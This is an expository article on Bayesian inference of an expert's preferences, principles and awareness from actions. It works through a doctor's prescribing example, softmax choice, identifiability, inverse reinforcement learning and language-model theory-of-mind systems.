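# Inferring an Expert's Preferences, Principles and Awareness from Observed Actions by Bayesian Updating

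## What it means to infer a mind from its actions

Economics, cognitive science, philosophy and machine learning share the problem of inferring mental states from behaviour. An observer watches a person act and tries to work out what that person wants, believes or is aware of, which the observer cannot see directly. A Bayesian observer assumes a model of how mental states produce actions, then uses it to infer which states probably led to the observed action. The person who acts is called the *expert*, though the expert's actions may contain errors.

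A doctor might keep prescribing an old drug after a newer one comes on the market for several reasons. She may think the newer drug's benefits don't justify its side effects, or she may have a rule against prescribing anything that lacks long-term safety data. She may doubt that the new drug works as well as its maker claims, or she may never have heard of it. Her prescriptions look the same in every case, but a health service that wants to change her habits needs to know the reason. A leaflet about the new drug would help if she had never heard of it, but would be wasted if she were following a rule.

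Each explanation of the doctor's conduct appeals to a different kind of *latent mental state*, a state that affects action but can't be observed directly. A *preference* is how the expert ranks outcomes, such as a modest cure with few side effects and a better cure with more. A *principle* is a rule that excludes or requires certain actions whatever the balance of outcomes, so the doctor with the rule does not weigh the new drug's benefits. A *belief* is the probability the expert assigns to some state of the world or to some effect of an action. *Awareness* is the set of options and considerations the expert has in mind. It differs from belief because a doctor who has never heard of the new drug assigns no probability to its working, not even a low one.

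### Bayes' rule in words

The observer begins with a *prior*, the probability of each explanation before the doctor has done anything. If every doctor in the hospital sat through a talk on the new drug last month, ignorance starts with a low prior. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed action supposing that a given explanation is true. It runs from the mind to the action, and a common mistake is to read it the other way round. The *posterior* is the probability of the explanation once the observer has taken the action into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

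P(state | action) = P(action | state) × P(state) / P(action)

The denominator is the overall probability of the action, averaged over all the explanations. It is the same for each explanation, so the update depends on how their likelihoods compare. In the doctor's case, every explanation makes prescribing the old drug about equally probable, so the observer's beliefs barely move from the prior. Another hundred similar prescriptions would change very little. The observer would learn more from a situation in which the explanations predict different actions, such as after the long-term data come out or a colleague mentions the new drug.

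An experiment with a cartoon mouse shows the prior and the likelihood favouring different conclusions. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe showed sixteen people animations of a mouse running towards a piece of cheese through a box with one internal wall. They told the viewers that the mouse had learned a more or less direct path. In one condition, the mouse took such a path from four different starting places. In the other, it ran each time to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box before going to the cheese. The first run was the same in both conditions. After every run, the viewers rated from 1 to 7 which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting place.

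Viewers who saw the detours at first favoured the direct route, as the others did, but grew more confident in the detour with each run. The paper explains this as Bayesian inference: the prior favours the simple goal of reaching the cheese, but the later runs are more probable if the mouse also wants to pass through the middle. In the direct condition, the four runs happened to pass through the same unmarked spot, so "reach the cheese by way of the middle" also fitted everything the viewers saw. They still favoured the simple goal because of the prior, since the paths alone gave them no reason to.

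### When more watching does not help

The viewers in the direct condition had too little data, and more data of the same kind, such as a run from a different corner where the direct route misses the middle of the box, would have settled the matter. The problem is worse when two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they give every possible observation the same probability. The likelihoods then cancel, and the odds between the two hypotheses stay where the prior put them, however long the observer watches. A mental state is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would reveal it, which requires that different values of the state produce different data. When a state is not identifiable, the posterior can still look certain. An observer who began with a strong prior ends with a confident posterior, and may mistake it for something learned from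 the data.

Philosophers of science call this problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give a harmless example and a troubling one. In the harmless one, economists use numerical utilities to describe choices under risk. Doubling all of a person's utilities and adding ten to each doesn't change the choices they imply, so infinitely many utility functions fit any set of choices. This hardly matters unless somebody wants to use the numbers to say that one person is more satisfied than another.

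The economist Amartya Sen gives a troubling example. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When only the medium and small apples are left, the guest takes the small. No ranking of the apples themselves can produce both choices, since removing the large apple should not reverse the order of the other two. The guest may be following a norm of politeness, or may have complicated preferences about eating in company, which include not taking the biggest apple on the plate. Either is a better explanation than irrationality. Because the principle and the preference lead to the same two choices, an observer cannot tell from those choices which one the guest is acting on.

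The rival explanations attribute different thoughts to the guest, so a truthful guest's account would depend on which explanation was correct. They may also imply different choices in situations that nobody has yet observed. Dietrich and List therefore do not conclude that there is no fact of the matter. Whether a state can be identified depends on the data. A state that an observer cannot recover from prescriptions alone may be recoverable from prescriptions together with what the doctor tells her patients. This matters in practice because it determines whether the observer should keep collecting the same records or get different ones.

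### From Ramsey to inverse planning

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He thought the measure should be how far the person would act on the belief, not how strongly they feel it, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". But actions also depend on desires. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may expect sun, or may not mind getting wet. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) explains how Ramsey proposed to separate beliefs from desires.

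The method starts with a proposition that the person does not care about either way, such as whether there is a dust storm on Mars. If she prefers sun to snow, an observer can offer her a choice between two bets. One gives her sun if there is a storm and snow if there is not, and the other gives the reverse. If she is indifferent between them, she must think the storm is exactly as likely as not, because otherwise she would choose the bet that gives sun in the likelier case. The observer has then learned one of her beliefs while knowing almost nothing about her desires, and can use bets on the storm to measure those desires. An outcome that she finds exactly as good as either bet lies halfway between sun and snow in value, and further bets of this kind divide the halves.

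The observer can now use the ruler to measure any of her other beliefs. Suppose a bet gives her sun if her train is late and snow if it is on time, and she finds it exactly as good as a sure outcome three quarters of the way up from snow to sun. Then her degree of belief that the train will be late is three quarters.

Ramsey's method assumes that people choose the option with the best expected consequences, given their own beliefs and desires. He admitted that this theory could not fit all the facts, but thought it a useful approximation "particularly in our self-conscious or professional life", which gives some support for applying it to experts. A more serious obstacle is that the method needs the person's ranking of every prospect, including odd bets, and nobody has such a ranking for a working doctor. An observer who only watches sees the choices that happen to come up that day, and these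 may never include the comparison needed to distinguish the doctor's beliefs from the doctor's desires.

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of "revealed preference" in a 1938 article. His aim, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. If she is consistent, she will not buy the second basket later when she can still afford the first. The theory leaves out beliefs because it presumes that the shopper knows what is on sale and what is in the baskets. It also presumes that her tastes stay the same between purchases. The theory fits the doctor badly because she may never have heard of the new drug. In that case she was not choosing between the two drugs, and her prescription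 does not reveal a preference for the old one.

In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied behaviour that unfolds over many steps, where an action often matters because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, searches for behaviour that earns a high total under a given reward function, which scores situations or actions. Their *inverse* reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

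Baker and colleagues considered their approach, *inverse planning*, close in spirit to this, but they wanted to explain how ordinary people interpret each other's actions. People attribute goals that have more structure than a score alone. For example, they might think an agent wants to get to the cheese, perhaps by a certain route. In inverse planning, the observer assumes that the agent usually, but not always, picks efficient means to its goal, and asks which goal would make the observed path a sensible plan.

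Infants seem to reason in a similar way. Baker and colleagues describe a study by György Gergely and others in which infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, most of the infants who had seen her do this with her hands free used their own heads, but only a few did if she had been holding a blanket around herself, and the rest used their hands. The same action supported different conclusions depending on what else the adult could have done. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) extended the framework to infer beliefs and desires together.

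Baker and his colleagues compare human viewers' guesses with the output of a Bayesian model. Close agreement is evidence about how people attribute mental states, but it does not show that the attributions are correct. An experiment with a cartoon mouse cannot test that, because the mouse has no goals. Baker does not assume that people always act rationally, but he claims that observers tend to explain others' behaviour by finding the mental states that make it look most rational. Such an observer will probably think the doctor has a good reason for choosing the old drug, whether or not she does.

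### A summary of choices or a cause of them

Samuelson's term leaves open what choices reveal. On a behavioural reading, a preference is a summary of choices, so "the doctor prefers the old drug" means that she picks it when both drugs are available. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a stark version of this view in "The case for mindless economics" (2008). They held that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories which imply the same choices are for all purposes the same. On a mental reading, a preference is a real state of the person that causes the choices.

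Dietrich and List defend the mental reading. They usefully separate the claim that choices are the only evidence economists may use from the claim that economic theories are only about choices and their patterns. The phrase "revealed preference" tends to blur the two. Somebody could accept the first claim and reject the second, much as archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists normally accept as real whatever their best theories require, such as electrons, unless they have independent reason to doubt the theories. The best theories of choice require something that plays the part of preferences and beliefs, so economists should treat these as real too, at least provisionally.

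The proviso about doubting the theories matters more than Dietrich and List seem to allow. Ramsey already conceded that the theory of expected value does not fit all the facts, and a reader who thinks it fits rather badly has the independent reason to doubt it that the argument allows for. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, reaches a similar conclusion from economists' working practice. He argues that they already treat preferences as a person's own comparative judgements of the alternatives, all things considered. He accepts this practice but objects to what many economists say about preferences, which conflicts with it.

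Some critics argue that the behavioural reading is incoherent because it cannot describe a choice without mentioning the chooser's beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this objection establishes only a "limited mentalism", in which the theorist needs mental states to say which options the agent is choosing between, but preference itself can remain a matter of behaviour. Other critics object that a pattern of choices can neither explain nor cause the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this assumes the wrong view of explanation, and that a theory can also explain by bringing many separate facts under one pattern.

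Vredenburgh's answer may be enough for an economist who wants to forecast the demand for apples. Thoma's concession matters more in the doctor's case, because the dispute is about whether the new drug is among her options. Even on a behavioural account of preference, the observer has to find out what the doctor is aware of, which her prescriptions do not show.

If a person's choices are perfectly consistent and involve no risk, exactly one ranking of the options fits them, and it makes no difference whether we call that ranking a summary of the choices or their cause. The difference matters in the case of Sen's guest. If preferences merely summarise choices, then "polite" and "has unusual tastes about apples in company" describe the same conduct, and an observer who has recorded the conduct has nothing left to find out. If mental states are real, at most one of these descriptions is the true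 explanation, and the observer may be unable to tell which. Inference is therefore harder on the mental reading, because the observer has to learn more from the same evidence. Models also have to meet a higher standard, since one that predicts every choice through the wrong mechanism is still a good summary but is wrong about the person's mind. Bayes' rule applies on either reading, but on the mental one the posterior is a probability that the expert really is in a certain state, and good predictions alone are not enough to justify it.

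A defender of the behavioural reading can answer that behaviour includes the choices people would make in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The doctor who has never heard of the new drug would probably try it if told about it, and the doctor with the rule would not, so their dispositions to choose differ and we need not mention minds. That seems right as far as it goes, and it limits the dispute to explanations that agree about every choice a person could face. But no observer has a record of all those choices. Someone who has only a doctor's past prescriptions and wants to predict what she will do once she hears about the drug has to form a view about why she wrote them.

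## How the update works, step by step

To infer why the doctor prescribes as she does, an observer first lists the possible explanations. Each must describe a joint mental state, which covers everything in her mind that bears on the choice: the options she is aware of, her beliefs, her preferences and any rules she follows. One part alone predicts very little. An observer who knows only that the doctor would favour the new drug can't predict whether she will prescribe it next, because she may not have heard of it.

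Four hypotheses about the doctor are enough. She may know about the new drug and favour it, know about it and dislike it, know about it and have a rule against prescribing it, or be unaware of it. "Dislike" covers both worry about side effects and doubt that the drug works, since either would make her less likely to prescribe it. The first hypothesis, which is new, is the only one under which she would usually prescribe the drug.

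The observer next assigns a prior probability to each explanation. Suppose the observer gives 0.4 to the doctor who favours the new drug, 0.3 to the one who dislikes it, 0.1 to the one with the rule and 0.2 to the one who is unaware, perhaps after seeing a survey of similar doctors. These numbers add up to one, so the observer is treating the list as complete. An explanation missing from the list has, in effect, a prior of zero, and its probability stays at zero whatever the doctor does, because Bayes' rule updates by multiplying the prior.

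### The softmax choice rule

The observer now needs the probability of each action under each hypothesis, and a *choice rule* supplies it. The simplest rule is that the expert always takes the best action. But then a single lapse by a doctor who favours the new drug would have a likelihood of zero, and the observer would drop the true hypothesis for good. The usual rule is softmax, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

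P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

U(a) is the value of action a to the expert. The sum runs over all the available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β is the *precision*, and it says how reliably the expert picks the better action. With only two drugs on offer, the formula depends on nothing but β and the gap in value between them:

P(old) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(old) − U(new))))

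When β is zero, the doctor picks each drug half the time. If the old drug is better by 2 units, she picks it 73 per cent of the time at a β of 0.5, 88 per cent at 1 and 98 per cent at 2. The rule also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. At a β of 1, she picks the worse drug 45 per cent of the time when the gap between the drugs is 0.2 units, but less than 1 per cent of the time when it is 5.

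Suppose β is 1. The doctor who favours the new drug values it 2 units above the old one, and the doctor who dislikes it values it 2 units below. They prescribe the old drug with probabilities 0.119 and 0.881 respectively. Under the other two hypotheses, the old drug is the only option, because either the rule excludes the new drug or the doctor has never heard of it. Softmax compares only the available options, so the numerator and denominator are equal and the probability of prescribing the old drug is exactly 1, whatever the value of β.

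Softmax has two common interpretations. In the first, the expert makes errors. For example, a doctor favours the new drug but is tired and picks the familiar name from a drop-down menu. In the second, she makes no errors, but her choice also depends on things the observer cannot see, such as a patient's request for the old drug. These hidden influences can be modelled as a random amount added to the value of each option, with the expert always taking the option with the highest total. Her choices then follow the softmax formula exactly if the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right) whose spread is proportional to 1/β.

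The two readings give the same probability for a single prescription but can differ over several. Slips are probably independent of each other, but a hidden influence may last. If the hospital pharmacy has run out of the new drug, for example, the shortage pushes every prescription that month towards the old one. Five old-drug prescriptions from a doctor who favours the new drug have a probability of about 0.00002 if each is a separate slip, but 0.119 if a single lasting influence explains them all. In the second case, the observer should learn no more from five prescriptions than from one. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help the doctor, because a choice made for a good reason doesn't need correcting as a slip does.

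The same rule works for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, if the observer can say what makes one step better than another. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 destinations on a map. One of their methods is a hand-built Bayesian planner. For each possible destination, the planner gives each step a probability that falls exponentially with the distance left to walk, and it multiplies these probabilities along the path. The researchers chose the value of β that predicted best on a separate set of walks. They treat the planner as an approximate upper limit on how well their neural networks could do, because they had built the simulated walkers to take nearly the shortest path, as the choice rule assumes. An observer cannot be sure that a working doctor's choices fit the rule.

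### Multiply, normalise, repeat

The doctor prescribes the old drug. The observer multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and gets 0.048, 0.264, 0.1 and 0.2. These products add up to 0.612, the denominator in Bayes' rule. The observer then divides each product by this total, which is called *normalising*, to get the posterior. For the next prescription, the observer uses this posterior as the new prior and repeats the calculation.

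| Hypothesis | Prior | P(old drug) | After one old-drug prescription | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware, favours the new drug | 0.4 | 0.119 | 0.078 | about 0 |
| Aware, dislikes it | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| Has a rule against it | 0.1 | 1 | 0.163 | 0.218 |
| Unaware of it | 0.2 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.436 |

The leading hypothesis, that the doctor favours the new drug, loses most of its probability almost at once. The probability that she dislikes the drug rises from 0.3 to 0.43 and then falls to 0.35, even though she keeps doing what a doctor who dislikes it would normally do. It rises because the first prescription is mainly evidence against her favouring the drug, and the other three hypotheses share the lost probability. After that, dislike loses probability to the two remaining hypotheses, which fit her choices slightly better. A doctor who merely dislikes the new drug would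 still prescribe it about one time in eight, and this doctor never has.

The observer could also wait for all five prescriptions and multiply each prior by its likelihood raised to the fifth power. The answer is the same if the doctor's state of mind does not change and, given that state, each prescription is independent of the others. If she prescribed the new drug on the sixth occasion, the observer would have to reject both the rule and unawareness, since each gave that action a probability of zero. The probability of dislike would then be more than 99.9 per cent, even though she had just prescribed the drug. Most people would guess that she had only now heard of it, but the observer cannot reach that conclusion after assuming that an unaware doctor stays unaware.

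People seem to update in roughly this way when evidence comes in stages. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen showed ten people eight sets of five pictures, each showing a robot's route to one of two charging stations. The participants knew that each robot preferred one station but also wanted to save energy, so it might settle for the nearer one. In one set, the robot kept choosing the red station, which was always closer, and only the fifth picture revealed that it preferred the blue one. The early pictures were weak evidence because a robot with either preference might have taken those routes. The researchers' Bayesian model matched the average ratings fairly well (R² = 0.78) without being fitted to them, although its estimates were more cautious than people's.

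After five prescriptions, the observer's probability that the doctor will next prescribe the old drug has risen from 0.61 to 0.96. But each explanation for her choices still has a probability below 0.5. This might be enough for a forecaster, but the health service still doesn't know whether to print the leaflet.

### Why some odds never change

In every column of the table, unawareness is twice as probable as the rule. The fifth prescription moved this ratio no more than the first did, and the five-hundredth would not move it either. To see why, take any two hypotheses, write out Bayes' rule for each and divide one by the other. The denominators cancel:

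P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

If two hypotheses are observationally equivalent, their likelihood ratio is 1 no matter how much data there is, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds.

The observer can learn from the prescriptions how much probability the two hypotheses deserve together. Their combined share rises from 0.3 to 0.49 after one prescription and 0.65 after five. If the doctor never prescribes the new drug, it approaches 1, with a third for the rule and two thirds for unawareness, the same ratio the observer chose before seeing any prescriptions. A colleague who started with 0.2 for the rule and 0.1 for unawareness would end with the opposite split after seeing the same prescriptions, and neither could use the doctor's record to persuade the other.

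Repeated observations can separate two explanations even when their likelihoods differ only slightly. Each old-drug prescription multiplies the odds of dislike against unawareness by 0.881, so the odds in favour of unawareness double about every five and a half prescriptions. The likelihoods under the rule and unawareness don't differ even that much while the doctor goes on as before. Informing her about the new drug would separate these two, and raising the stakes for her patients can help separate a rule from a strong dislike.

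### Adding up over the states that do not matter

To decide about the leaflet, the health service only needs to know whether the doctor is aware of the drug. The observer calculates the probability of this by *marginalising*, which here means adding up the probabilities of all the joint states in which she is aware of the drug, whatever else they contain. She is aware of it in three of the four hypotheses, and their combined probability starts at 0.8, falls to 0.67 after one prescription and reaches 0.56 after five.

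To find the probability that the doctor has heard of the drug, the observer adds the probabilities of all the joint states in which that is true. After five prescriptions, dislike and the rule together come to 0.564, so the doctor is more likely than not to have heard of it. Relying on the most probable joint state can give the wrong answer, since here that state is unawareness, at 0.436. The probability of each joint state also depends on how finely the observer divides them. If dislike were split into two hypotheses, one about side effects and one about whether the drug works, each would be less probable than dislike was as a whole, but the probability of awareness would be the same.

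Marginalising also lets an observer infer one mental state without assuming values for the others. Baker's framework, which infers beliefs and desires together, averages the joint posterior over desires to get a posterior over beliefs alone. An observer who is unsure of β can likewise put a prior on it and average over its possible values.

### When there are too many hypotheses to list

With four hypotheses, the observer can work out every product and add them up. This method, called *enumeration*, gives the exact posterior. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes memo, a programming language that makes such models quicker to write. It has built-in words like "knows", "wants" and "chooses", and it runs on graphics processors for speed. The modeller sets out how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and can use the same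 model to predict an action or to infer the mental states behind it.

Enumerating joint states is difficult because their number multiplies with each added unknown. In Doering and colleagues' simulation, a pedestrian may believe that each of 24 destinations is open or closed, which allows nearly 17 million different sets of beliefs, even before counting possible preferences. The researchers used only ten of these sets to keep the problem small. A complete list is impossible if a hypothesis contains a quantity that can take any value, such as the exact size of the doctor's utility gap. The observer can try a grid of values instead, but a grid over many quantities soon becomes unmanageable too.

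*Markov chain Monte Carlo* replaces the list with a random walk. At each step, the computer proposes a move from the current hypothesis to another and compares their products of prior and likelihood. It always accepts a move to a higher product, and accepts a move to a lower one with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. After one old-drug prescription, the product is 0.264 for dislike and 0.1 for the rule, so the computer would accept a proposed move from dislike to the rule 38 per cent of the time and would always accept the move back. If the walk can reach every hypothesis and each move is proposed as often as its reverse, the share of time spent at each hypothesis approaches its posterior probability. The method avoids calculating the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is a sum over every hypothesis. But the walk can take a long time to find a good explanation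 that is very different from the current one, and the computer has to restart it, or at least run it for longer, whenever a new action changes the products.

*Particle filtering* suits an observer who wants an answer after every action. The computer starts with many guesses, or particles, distributed in proportion to the prior. A thousand particles for the doctor would include 400 for the hypothesis that she favours the new drug, 300 for dislike, 100 for the rule and 200 for unawareness. When she prescribes the old drug, the computer weights each particle by the likelihood and draws a new thousand in proportion to the weights. On average, the new set contains about 78, 432, 163 and 327 particles respectively, which matches the exact posterior. Direct calculation is simpler with so few hypotheses, but the procedure is the same when each particle is a detailed guess about a pedestrian's beliefs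 and destination.

The filter can lose hypotheses. By the fourth old-drug prescription, probably no particle still represents a doctor who favours the new drug. If the doctor then began to prescribe the new drug regularly, exact Bayesian updating would raise the probability of that hypothesis, but the filter would have no copies of it left to multiply. Programmers usually guard against this by using more particles or by occasionally adding new guesses.

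All these methods require the observer to calculate the likelihood, which is sometimes impossible. Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, for example, had no usable formula for the learning process that produced their robot's route. They tried different values for the two charging stations, let a simulated robot learn to move around the same grid under each setting, and compared its route with the observed one. They gave more weight to settings that produced a closer match. The simulation replaces the likelihood calculation but requires an extra assumption about which routes count as similar.

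### Using a language model to build the hypotheses

In every example so far, a person had to write the list of hypotheses and decide how each one leads to action. Several research groups have used a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to do this instead, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about why people do things.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses about what someone wants and to estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. It then applies Bayes' rule to these estimates with ordinary arithmetic. In the paper's first test, a character walks past a Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that a Japanese one is closed, and turns back to eat Chinese food. The best-fitting explanation is that the character likes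 Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 20 hypotheses, and the researchers gave each an equal prior probability. The combined method assigned 48.4 per cent to the best-fitting hypothesis. When the researchers asked the language model for the probabilities directly, it gave that hypothesis 1.2 per cent, or 11.9 per cent if they told it to reason step by step. With two more elaborate prompting methods, the model assigned increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, which is what the character ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the character turned back anyway, the combined method gave the Japanese-first hypothesis only 0.3 per cent. The language model could apparently judge single actions well enough but was bad at combining those judgements over a whole route.

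AutoToM goes further and lets the language model decide which mental states to include. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, designed it to answer questions about characters in short stories. It first extracts what happened and when, then proposes a small model with only the mental states that the question seems to need. For each state, the language model suggests a few possible values and AutoToM discards the implausible ones. The language model also estimates each link in the chain, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal. AutoToM multiplies these estimates and marginalises over everything that the question does not ask about. For a character's present belief b, given the situation s and the action a, the calculation is:

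P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) × P(b | b′, o) × P(o | s) × P(b′) × P(g)

Here g is the goal, b′ is the earlier belief, and o is what the character observed. The sum runs over all three. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so normalising can wait until the end.

AutoToM then scores the model. The score is the negative of the answer's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, minus a small penalty for each mental state in the model. If the score is below a threshold, AutoToM adds the mental state that raises it most. If no state raises it enough, AutoToM adds an earlier moment of the story. In one example, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model left out her action and gave a probability of 0.50. An even split between two answers has the highest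 possible entropy, 0.693, so the score after the penalty was −0.733. This was below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM added her goal and her action. These help because a florist who wants a fine bouquet is unlikely to use roses she thinks are damaged.

This procedure stops once one answer is probable enough, so it can stop on a wrong answer. With a penalty as small as the one in Kavya's case, it stops on a two-answer question once one answer reaches about 64 per cent. Suppose AutoToM began with a model of the doctor that contained only her preference. After one old-drug prescription, the model would give a probability of 85 per cent that she dislikes the new drug, and the search would end before testing any other explanation. AutoToM can add goals, beliefs, observations and one character's beliefs about another. It has no separate variable for a rule or for an option the person never thought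 of, although the language model might suggest "has never heard of it" as a belief.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that the language model's likelihood estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. These errors compound over a long record. The doctor's prescriptions should never change the odds between the rule and unawareness. But if the model gave an old-drug prescription a probability of 1 under the rule and 0.95 under unawareness, then after fifty prescriptions the rule would seem more than six times as likely as unawareness. AutoToM also did worse when the researchers made it use every moment in a story. An ideal Bayesian would not expect to lose accuracy by using more information, so the drop suggests that the estimates contain errors of this sort.

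The first version of AutoToM averaged 80.9 per cent on five standard test sets. GPT-4o, which supplied its estimates, scored 63.4 per cent when it answered alone. When the researchers chose the mental states by hand instead of leaving the choice to the language model, AutoToM's average rose by less than two points, to 82.7 per cent. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zhang, Jin and colleagues claim that AutoToM outperforms large reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length, and that its confidence resembles people's.

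### What the test questions measure

High scores on these tests may depend less on reasoning about minds than they appear to. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspected that language models fail mostly because they lose track of the story. They built a system that calls a language model three times. The first call lists where everything is at the start, and the second turns the story into a series of simple actions. An ordinary program then works through the actions, rejects impossible ones, and records where each object is and what each character has seen or heard. In the third call, the language model uses this record to answer the question. Two of their tests were also used to evaluate AutoToM: MMToM-QA, about one person's actions around a house, and MuMA-ToM, about several people who act and talk.

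| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Three calls, without the program's record | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| AutoToM, as reported earlier | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| Three calls, with the program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People, as reported earlier | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that systems lose marks on these tests mainly for poor reading and poor record-keeping. They wrote their program's rules with such stories in mind, so it has an advantage here that it would lose elsewhere. Some mistakes remained even with better records, and of the 40 that they inspected, 27 came from faulty reasoning about a correct record. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there, and the language model concluded that she had been looking for chips. An observer who asked how likely Karen was to leave the chips if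 she wanted them would have avoided that mistake.

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reports still higher scores on all five of AutoToM's tests. Its system also tracks what each character could have observed, and lets beliefs change only in response to those observations. It then rejects any answer that contradicts the resulting record. Its best average was 95.9 per cent, 13.5 points above the figure the paper gives for AutoToM. Some of that gap may come from the language models, since the best UserHarness result used Claude Opus and AutoToM's original results used the older GPT-4o. But a newer model is not enough by itself, because GPT-5.4 averaged only 72.6 per cent when the researchers asked it the questions directly.

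Neither of these later systems calculates a posterior with Bayes' rule. They don't need one because, in most of the stories, only one answer is consistent with the record once the reader knows who saw what. The doctor's prescriptions, by contrast, are consistent with all four hypotheses about her, since even a doctor who favours the new drug sometimes prescribes the old one. To tell the hypotheses apart, the observer has to consider how often such a doctor would do so.

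## What choices reveal about preferences when the reasoning is known

Suppose the observer knows that the doctor has heard of the new drug and has no rule against prescribing it. The observer also knows what the doctor expects each drug to do and how her preferences lead to her choices. Only her preferences are unknown. No real observer knows this much, but any uncertainty that remains here will also remain when the observer knows less.

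### One-off choices

Softmax makes it easy to work back from choices to values. The observer divides the probability of one choice by the probability of the other and takes the logarithm. Everything cancels except the gap in value:

log(P(old) / P(new)) = β × (U(old) − U(new))

If a doctor prescribes the old drug 88 per cent of the time and the new one otherwise, the log ratio of the two probabilities is about 2. If β is 1, she values the old drug about 2 units more than the new one. With three drugs, the observer can also check whether the gaps are consistent. If the old drug is 2 units above the new one and the new one is 1 unit above a third, the old drug should be 3 units above the third. If not, the doctor does not choose by softmax.

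The zero point of the utility scale stays unknown, as with any utilities inferred from choices, so the observer can't tell whether the doctor thinks both drugs are excellent or both are poor. To learn whether she would rather prescribe nothing, the observer needs to see choices she made when that was an option.

The scale is also unknown unless the observer can learn β separately. A log ratio of 2 may come from a doctor with a β of 1 who sees a gap of 2 units, or from a more reliable doctor with a β of 2 who sees a gap of 1. Both doctors will choose between these drugs with the same probabilities, so a forecaster can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone comparing doctors. If one doctor has a log ratio of 4 and another has a log ratio of 2, the first may care more about side effects or may make fewer slips.

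Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, ran into this problem when they estimated the weights people place on their own payoffs and other people's. Weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 could predict the same choices as weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and their fitting program often failed to converge. They added a small penalty for large weights, which made the program converge but pulled the estimates slightly towards zero.

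### Choices that lead to further choices

A doctor may order a blood test that she and the patient both dislike, because the result will help her choose a treatment. An observer who considered the test in isolation would conclude that she likes blood tests. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs a model of what each action leads to.

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, such as the patient's possible conditions, and a set of actions. The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of what happened earlier. The reward r(s,a) is what the expert gains immediately from taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the next visit is worth 9 now.

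The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × Σ p(s′|s,a) × V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(s,a))

Together these lines make up the *soft Bellman equation*. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the highest Q available in state s. The soft version replaces this maximum with a smooth function that is always slightly higher when there is more than one action. Each V depends on other Vs, so a computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the numbers stop changing. When γ is below 1, they always converge to the same solution, whatever the starting guess. The expert then chooses by softmax, with Q in place of U.

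Ramachandran and Amir used a model of this kind in 2007 for *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Rawat and Rust (2026) describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer puts a prior on reward functions, solves the decision process for a proposed reward function, and uses softmax to calculate the likelihood of the expert's recorded actions. The observer then samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

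Economists already had a very similar method, called *dynamic discrete choice*. John Rust, who co-wrote the survey, published it in 1987 and applied it to decisions about when to replace bus engines. He attributed the variation in the expert's choices to hidden influences. The expert knows that more of these will arise later, and the soft V accounts for this. Ramachandran and Amir attributed the variation to errors, and calculated V as though the expert would make none in future.

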